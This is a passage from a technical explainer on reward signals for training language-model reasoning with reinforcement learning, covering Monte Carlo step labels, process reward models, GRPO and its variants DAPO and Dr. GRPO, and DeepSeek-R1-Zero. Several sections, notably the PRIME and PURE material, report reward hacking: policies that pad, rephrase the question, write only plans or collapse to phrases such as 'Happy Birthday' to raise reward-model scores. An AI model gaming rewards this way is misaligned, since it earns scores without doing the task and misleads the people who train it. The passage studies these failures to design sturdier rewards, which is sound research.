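The wrong first step in the counting problem includes 07 among the two-digit numbers, but a strong completer may notice the error and reach 18 in seven completions out of eight. The false step then gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. A correct step can also be mislabeled. Suppose a solution starts by proposing the other method from the previous section, which subtracts the 72 two-digit numbers without a 7 from 90. A weak completer may keep forgetting that the first digit can't be 0, count 9 × 9 = 81 such numbers and answer 9. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight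 completions fail and the step gets a label of 0.

Sampling also adds error. At a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of a soft label from eight completions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. The label is exactly 0.5 only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 completions per step. At the same success rate, at least one of eight completions succeeds 99.6% of the time, so the hard label has almost no sampling error, but only because nearly every such step gets the same label.

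More completions therefore make soft labels more accurate but can make hard labels less accurate. For the wrong opening above, the hard label is mistaken 19% of the time with four completions, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time, and agreement fell as the number of completions rose. The 86% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and the team used a smaller completer and more completions for its training data. The labels were also clearly worse when the completer had not trained on the problems, which suggests they would be less accurate on new ones.

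### Monte Carlo, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team first followed Math-Shepherd's recipe on a larger scale and got disappointing results. They then trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. One test was to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets. The other was to find the first error in each of ProcessBench's expert-checked solutions, or report that there was none. The F1 score for this second test combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and is low if either is low.

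| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy choosing among 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels came from the smallest dataset but were the best for finding errors. The last three rows rank in the opposite order for choosing among solutions, but the differences in that column are small, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing among solutions is scored only by final answers, so a PRM that accepts a solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer does better than one that rejects it.

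The comparison with human labels is not fully controlled, because PRM800K contains different solutions to different problems. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model given written instructions, labeled the same solutions as the Monte Carlo method, and the better source of labels depended on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0, against 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, it scored only 19.8 against 36.1 and rejected almost half of the correct solutions. This would be expected if the completer often fails to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems, since the PRM would then be trained to score those steps too low.

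Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step test this method most directly, because scoring by completion can easily miss the error. ProcessBench has 94 such solutions from MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 9.6% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 50.0%.

The team also looked for the best way to label steps using completions alone. They tried requiring more than one, more than two, and so on up to seven successes in eight before calling a step correct. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and Math-Shepherd's own rule, the most lenient, worked best. This makes sense if sound but difficult steps are common, since a stricter rule would mark many of them as errors. With a PRM trained this way, using the last step's score worked better than OpenAI's method of multiplying the step scores. Multiplying is reasonable when each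 score is the probability that its step is correct, but Monte Carlo scores all predict the same final result, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly.

To fix this, the team kept only solutions for which the completions and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a PRM trained on those matched the one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. A 7-billion-parameter PRM built this way from more data reached an F1 of 73.5. Its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions was 67.6%, finally higher than that of majority voting.

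It may be possible to train a PRM without completions. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, took Math-Shepherd's solutions, discarded the step labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. Their PRM gives every partial solution a probability of containing an error, and training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, giving the most weight to the highest. It located errors better than earlier PRMs trained on final answers, including those that use completions. But the method assumes that a solution reaches a wrong answer exactly when one of its steps is wrong, and the 94 solutions above are counterexamples.

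### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

A reward based on completions could use the estimated chance of success directly or use how much a step changes it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding the change. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step lowered the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.75 in the first and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 in the second. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the first and credits its latest step for the good work of earlier ones. The change, called the step's advantage, is −0.05 for the first and +0.20 for the second. Because a promising solution is still worth keeping, Setlur and colleagues add the advantage to the chance of success, so that search and training also explore steps that make progress from unpromising positions.

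They also argue that a different model, which they call the prover, should do the completing. In their method, the policy gradient weights each step by

Q^π + α · A^μ

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that the prover is the policy itself. Since A^π = Q^π − V^π, the weight becomes (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π. The last term is a baseline, so on average the bonus only makes the updates larger.

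Very strong and very weak provers are little help in scoring steps, because a very strong one can solve the problem after a good or bad step and a very weak one fails after both. One way to make a moderately stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right, which turns a success rate of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. On a hard problem where two openings lead to success 10% and 2% of the time, the gap in success rate is 0.08 for the policy and 0.27 for a prover with four attempts. On the easier counting problem, a prover with 32 attempts succeeds 81% of the time even after the wrong opening, and the gap shrinks from 0.75 for the policy to 0.19. The prover must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps help, because a step towards a solution that only the prover can carry out doesn't help the policy.

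A prover can be weaker than the policy and meet both conditions. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, and the 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both. Adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than six percentage points over rewarding outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the training samples. They trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress, using 20 completions per partial solution instead of eight. The extra completions matter because progress is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight completions at each end, the estimate of a true change from 0.50 to 0.80 has a standard error of 0.23.

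This is better evidence for step rewards in training than Math-Shepherd's, but the solutions were at most 512 tokens long, much shorter than what reasoning models now write. There is also no method for choosing a good prover as the policy improves, and errors in the learned verifier limit the result.

### The theory of outcome and step data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage under any policy is safe to use as a step reward, because the policy with the highest total advantage is also the best by the original reward. For text, this follows from the first section, which showed that the advantages in a solution add up to the final reward minus the starting value. If the prover is fixed, the policy being trained can't change that starting value, so it can raise its total advantage only by raising the final reward.

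Using the chance of success as the reward carries no such guarantee. Suppose each step's reward is the chance of success after that step. A solution that opens correctly (0.80) and then finishes (1.00) earns 1.80. If it restates the question in between, it earns another 0.80, even though the chance of success hasn't changed and the advantage is therefore zero. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy under this kind of reward loses at least a third of the maximum true reward. Setlur and colleagues found in practice that training on a strong prover's chances of success produced policies that only rephrased the question. Math-Shepherd's step rewards are also chances of success, and the section on PRIME and PURE describes how policies trained on them behave.

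The main theorem in the same paper is about how much data learning requires. Process data record a reward for each step, and outcome data record only the total. It seems that outcome data should be far less informative, because many different assignments of credit to steps give the same total. The proposed method fits a step-reward function r̂ whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. With high probability, for any policy π:

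|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

The left side is the error in the policy's expected reward when r̂ replaces the true step rewards. H is the horizon (the number of steps), n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

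To guarantee an error of ε, n must grow in proportion to H³ · C / ε². Standard methods that learn from step rewards already need data in proportion to C / ε², so learning from outcomes increases the data needed by a factor at most polynomial in the horizon. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight, whereas earlier analyses allowed exponential growth. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same states. If r̂ were too high early in a solution and too low later, the errors could cancel within that solution. But when many beginnings and many endings meet in one state, the errors can't cancel in every combination, so if r̂ fits the totals well, its partial sums must also be nearly right.

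The theorem requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and the data to cover everything the learned policy might do. It also requires a fixed dataset, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning that keeps sampling new rollouts. Jia and colleagues leave that extension open.

Coverage is the biggest difficulty for language models. Imagine a task with 20 two-way choices, where the data came from a policy that made each good choice 60% of the time and the new policy makes it 90% of the time. If the state after each choice doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so the last state records all 20 choices and C is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. In discussing training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level their measure of coverage becomes essentially the exponential one that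 the theorem was meant to avoid.

The theorem also applies only to the reward recorded in the totals. If that reward is given for a correct final answer, no amount of outcome data will make r̂ penalize an invalid step that leads to a correct answer.

So the theorem weakens the case that learning from outcomes must be exponentially harder, but it doesn't show that step labels are unnecessary for language models. The experimental results are also mixed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that PRMs are better than ORMs at ranking finished solutions but not as rewards in reinforcement learning, probably because PRMs have had too little training data and give noisy scores. Math-Shepherd and *Rewarding Progress* both report that PRMs are better as rewards too, on small models and short solutions.

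## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training on automatically checked final answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and rewarding it only for giving the right final answer in the required format. The training used no step labels, learned reward models or example solutions. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output to help train R1, whose own output is more readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes both models, came out as a preprint in January 2025. A revised version appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

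### The template and the reward

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. DeepSeek therefore placed each problem in a short template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first reasons inside one pair of tags and then answers inside another. The template had no instructions to check the work or use a particular method, because DeepSeek wanted to see what training alone would produce.

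A base model's score depends partly on the prompt template, and so does any improvement measured from that score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several templates on six base models. V3-Base was the least likely of the six to answer a question without a template, and R1-Zero's template made it more likely to answer. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's.

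DeepSeek gave equal weight to rewards for accuracy and format. It measured accuracy with an answer checker in mathematics and with test cases in programming. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems in its reinforcement-learning data, along with programming, science and logic problems. It left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Checkers also misjudge some final answers, as a later section describes.

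### Accuracy and length during training

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem and averaged their accuracy. The two versions of the paper report different final figures for R1-Zero:

| Version | Before training | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
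| Preprint, January 2025 | 15.6% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| *Nature*, September 2025 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 79.8% |

The press release from Nature Asia also gives 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. R1-Zero's scores in the preprint and in *Nature* differ by about two problems. In the revised paper, DeepSeek describes raising the limit on solution length at step 8,200, after which both accuracy and length jumped. This change probably explains most of the difference. The revision also makes the later training stages seem less important, because R1's lead over R1-Zero fell from 8.8 percentage points in the preprint to 1.9 in *Nature*, which is less than one problem.

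Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On the easier levels of the MATH dataset, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

Solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule explicitly rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution from partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the right incentives can lead a model to develop problem-solving strategies by itself.

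There are reasons to be careful with that interpretation. When Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base 500 MATH problems, it wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but solutions containing them were not necessarily more accurate. Its use of "wait" also increased sharply only after step 8,000, about when DeepSeek raised the length limit, so the higher limit may have contributed.

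The base model had also been trained on a great deal of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that the pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning identified and strengthened the good ones. Lambert similarly reports that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. A later section discusses whether it adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

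### The stages DeepSeek added for R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. Nothing in its reward discouraged this, and DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from pretraining text that was mostly Chinese and English. To make R1, it went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of long, readable solutions. Many of these were correct R1-Zero solutions that people, and then another model, had rewritten in a conversational first-person style.
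2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. It sampled new solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 with correct answers and readable text. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning once more, using fixed rules for reasoning problems and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

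In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek warns that R1's lively first-person reasoning mostly reflects choices made in preparing the data and may lead users to trust the model too much.

The 800,000 examples from the third stage also let smaller models learn by imitating a stronger one. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on them gave 72.6% on AIME, while more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same base model gave only 47.0%.

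### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

DeepSeek says it used fixed rules in R1-Zero mainly to avoid reward hacking. It found that the model being trained may exploit a neural reward model over a long training run, and that retraining the reward model to prevent this takes extra computation and complicates the process. It had further objections to process reward models (PRMs): steps are hard to define in general reasoning, models do not label them reliably enough, and human labeling does not scale. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for reranking solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

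There is little published evidence for this. DeepSeek reports no measurements comparing a PRM with the answer checker. Its one example of reward hacking involves the helpfulness model, whose scores kept rising during training while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek trained that model on rankings of responses to general requests, so its failure is only weak evidence about reward models trained to judge mathematics.

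DeepSeek had also used a learned reward model successfully a year earlier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a reward model built from data like Math-Shepherd's to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, which reached 51.7% on MATH. Those solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long. R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps on much longer solutions, so it would have had far more opportunity to exploit flaws in a reward model.

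### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to avoid training PPO's value network, which predicts the final reward from a partial solution. This prediction is especially hard in long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

GRPO samples G rollouts of the same problem, o₁ to o_G, and maximizes:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Dᵢₜ } ]

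Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1

The clipped term, including the ratio ρᵢₜ, is the same as in PPO. |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The advantage Aᵢ is the difference between the rollout's reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

Dᵢₜ estimates the KL divergence from one token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 − ln 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. The estimate is never negative, and its average over sampled tokens equals the true divergence. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so a longer solution gets a larger total penalty. DeepSeek thinks this may stop solutions from getting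 longer, and GRPO avoids this problem by keeping the penalty out of the reward.

Suppose two of eight rollouts for the counting problem reach the correct answer, 18. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in a wrong rollout gets the same −0.58, even if the opening steps are correct.

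*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula for the advantages. If k of N rollouts are correct, each correct rollout gets +√((N − k)/k) and each incorrect one gets −√(k/(N − k)). A single success among eight rollouts therefore gets +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

When all eight rollouts get the same reward, the advantages are all zero. Software usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. The rewards are all the same in less than 1% of groups when the policy solves a problem half the time, but in 66% when its success rate is 5% or 95%. The format reward also cancels out once all the rollouts follow the format. If all eight answers are wrong but only some follow the format, the group trains the policy on format alone.

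GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be convenience. On MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was left at its default, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned that setting. PPO still needed a value network and the extra tuning runs.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the standard deviation puts rewards on a common scale, but it also changes what training maximizes. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) work out the new objective for rewards of 0 and 1.

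Take a problem that the policy solves with probability p, and suppose the group is large enough that its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the average update is:

E[ (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The denominator is the same for every rollout, so it can move outside the average. Subtracting p doesn't change the average gradient, as the first section showed for any baseline. That leaves E[r · ∇ log π], the ordinary policy gradient, which equals ∇p because the expected reward is p. GRPO therefore multiplies each problem's ordinary policy-gradient update by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

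The implied objective is the function U(p) whose gradient equals this update. By the chain rule, ∇U = U′(p) · ∇p, so U′(p) must be 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function 2 arcsin √p fits. The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and the derivative of √p is 1/(2√p), so the derivative of the whole is:

2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the problems instead of the average success rate. Raising one problem's success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to its term in this average, while raising another's from 1% to 11% adds 0.48. Both changes would add the same amount to the average success rate.

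Real groups are small, which weakens the effect considerably. The third row of the table uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups.

| Training method | Implied utility | Weight at p = 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean, very large groups | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | Between the two above | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
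| Imitating a fixed number of correct solutions per problem | ln p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

In very large groups, a problem with a 1% success rate gets five times the weight of one with a 50% rate. In groups of eight, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, because most groups for the harder problem contain no correct answers and contribute nothing.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these utilities to the plain success rate. They point out that a policy able to solve every problem every time would maximize all of them, so the choice mainly affects the course of training and the results for models that must do worse on some problems to improve on others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a statistical argument for GRPO's choice. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise in the updates about equal across problems, but it also gives extra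 weight to the easiest and hardest ones.

### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

Liu and colleagues consider this extra weight a bias, and they identify a second bias in the division by solution length. Suppose that two wrong rollouts in the example have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but after the division, each token of the short one gets −0.0058 and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. The division therefore penalizes long wrong solutions less per token than short ones. Among correct rollouts, it favors short solutions.

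Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions, so the advantage is just the reward minus the group's average. In the example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update is then exactly (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate, or 7/8 of it for groups of eight. It is smaller than the full gradient because each rollout's baseline includes its own reward. The leave-one-out method in *Back to Basics* averages only the other seven rewards, which makes the average update equal to the full gradient.

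In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong solutions from growing steadily longer without reducing reasoning performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with it for 27 hours on eight GPUs, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Every popular open-source PPO program they examined also divided by solution length, so the length problem was not limited to GRPO.

They suggest that this bias may account for some of the growth in R1-Zero's solutions. That is possible but uncertain, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*, treats each solution as a whole and doesn't divide by its length, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't make clear which version the training code used. The bias also can't explain longer correct solutions, since it pushes those to be shorter.

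### DAPO: clipping and uninformative groups

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. With standard GRPO, their model scored 30% on AIME 2024, far below DeepSeek's 47%, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised their score to 50%.

One problem was that the policy's solutions to the same question soon became nearly identical, which left few differences for training to learn from. DAPO attributes this partly to clipping. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit is 20% above a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, but one with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If no update went past the limit, a token would need 22 batches of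 rollouts to get from 1% to 50% with the 20% limit and 16 with the 28% limit.

DAPO also discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, because they don't contribute to the update, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this step, the update gets noisier as the policy improves, because more groups are all correct. With DAPO's groups of sixteen, a problem with a 95% success rate produces an all-correct group 44% of the time. The extra sampling requires more rollouts per step, but the team found that training still reached the same accuracy sooner.

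DAPO also averages over all the tokens in a group instead of within each solution first, so a token counts the same in a long solution as in a short one. It replaces the sudden penalty for exceeding the length limit with a gradual one, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct solution of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5 from its reward. Unlike Dr. GRPO, DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation.

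| Changes so far | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring solutions cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + discarding uninformative groups | 50% |

Discarding uninformative groups gave the largest gain, but the team added the changes in only one order, so some of that gain may depend on the changes added before it. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but not necessarily half the computing, since each step can involve many discarded rollouts.

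### The recipe in late 2026

These repairs are now standard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, teaches Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the leave-one-out baseline as fixes for particular symptoms, such as solutions that get longer without getting more accurate. New methods also build on them. For example, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from DAPO and gives more weight to difficult problems, the opposite of what Dr. GRPO does.

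The amount of reinforcement learning has changed far more than the formula. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning in three models. The figures for the two newer models are estimates, based mostly on the number of GPUs and the length of each run.

| Model | Pretraining GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning GPU-hours | Ratio |
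|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

The figure for Inkling's pretraining is the least certain, because Thinking Machines published the duration but not the number of GPUs. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling rollouts and uses the hardware less fully. But these uncertainties are too small to explain the rise from 5% to more than 100%. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024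 to 55% in late 2026.

Much of this new computing goes to tasks unlike R1-Zero's. Large runs now train models in about a million different environments, where a rollout can include tool use as well as a written solution. Many developers also use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train one final model to imitate them all. Few developers could repeat R1-Zero's starting conditions exactly, because they now add reasoning examples to the training data before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert doubts whether a base model with almost no training in step-by-step reasoning still exists, even inside the leading companies.

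## PRIME and PURE: keeping step rewards from being exploited

When a policy trains against a fixed process reward model (PRM), it can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates, so its PRM score rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites two examples. In one, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.11% with an answer reward and 31.16% with a PRM reward. In the other, rewording a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a PRM.

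### Higher scores without better answers

The accuracy figures come from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. One copy was rewarded for right answers, and another was rewarded with the product of a PRM's scores for its steps. The two results belong to separately trained models, although Gupta and Joshi print them with an arrow between them, which looks like one model's decline. On a set of hard problems, the PRM reward rose quickly during training while the share of right answers hardly moved. In one example, the policy wrote neatly numbered steps that scored highly but contained a basic geometrical error.

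The damage depended on both the policy and the PRM. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the same PRM, training on the PRM reward gave 92.00% on GSM8K, compared with 92.33% for the answer reward. Replacing the PRM with Math-Shepherd's, which Agrawal and colleagues consider weaker, raised the MATH-500 score from 14.2% to 36.2%, apparently with the same small policy. So a PRM that is better at judging solutions isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

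The 43% figure comes from *Reward Under Attack* by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), who trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with a PRM, Skywork-1.5B, as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they had GPT-4o reword the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

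The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't reflect better mathematics, since almost all the answers were still wrong. AIME problems are also far too hard for a policy of this size, so its accuracy was unlikely to improve much. The experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise without correct answers, but it doesn't show how the same PRM would work on problems the policy could solve.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried a PRM from the Qwen team that looks for the first wrong step, and used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this sentence a high score because it contains no error. The same PRM had earlier resisted a direct attack, in which an optimizer searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that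 would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Those solutions still contained their errors after the strings were added, whereas the policy could avoid errors by leaving out the mathematics.

### PURE: taking the minimum instead of the sum

Reinforcement learning normally credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main reason policies exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum of those rewards instead.

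Suppose a PRM scores three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the third step is wrong. The policy then adds two harmless steps, such as restating the result, each of which scores 0.9. The table shows the return of each step, meaning the reward credited to it.

| Step | PRM score | Sum, three steps | Sum, five steps | PURE, three steps | PURE, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
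| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 (padding) | 0.9 | – | 1.8 | – | 0 |
| 5 (padding) | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | – | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, padding nearly doubles the return of the whole solution and multiplies the return of the wrong step by ten. With PURE, padding changes neither return, because every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score, and later steps get 0.

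In practice, PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. If the third step scored −0.5, the first three steps would each have a return of −0.5 and the padding after them would have a return of 0, so training would discourage the path that led to the error and ignore the padding. The drawback is that the two correct steps get the same return as the mistake, much as they would with an answer reward.

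Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the padding raises the average in the example from 0.67 to 0.76. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of exploitation in training. When the reward was 40% average step score and 60% overall verdict, both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily.

PURE needs only a small change to existing software. It multiplies each step's score rᵢ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and then adds up the results as usual:

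rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. In the example, the total is then 0.201 without padding and 0.203 with it, so the incentive to pad almost disappears.

They trained their own PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, then trained policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version used only PRM scores, and another used only answer checks. A third used PRM scores on every problem and answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

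| Starting model | Untrained | PRM reward | Answer reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Summing the step rewards instead of taking their minimum made training collapse at training step 25, even with the answer checks included. The PRM scored opening steps that planned the solution higher than the steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to write plans without solving the problems. With the minimum, the runs that used a PRM matched the MATH-500 accuracy of the run trained on answer rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

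Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the best average in the table, 53.3%, with the combined reward, but most of the lead over the answer reward comes from one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 competition problems, the model scored 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with the answer reward, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. The combined reward's advantage is more convincing for the other two models, where it is still over three percentage points without that test.

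Cheng and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, so the figures for the PRM reward alone also leave out a later failure. By step 270, the policy trained on PRM scores alone was exploiting them, as happened in every such experiment. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores strengthens the incentive to exploit this, because every further step could lower the reward. The minimum can therefore reward the policy for writing too little, whereas a sum rewards it for writing too much.

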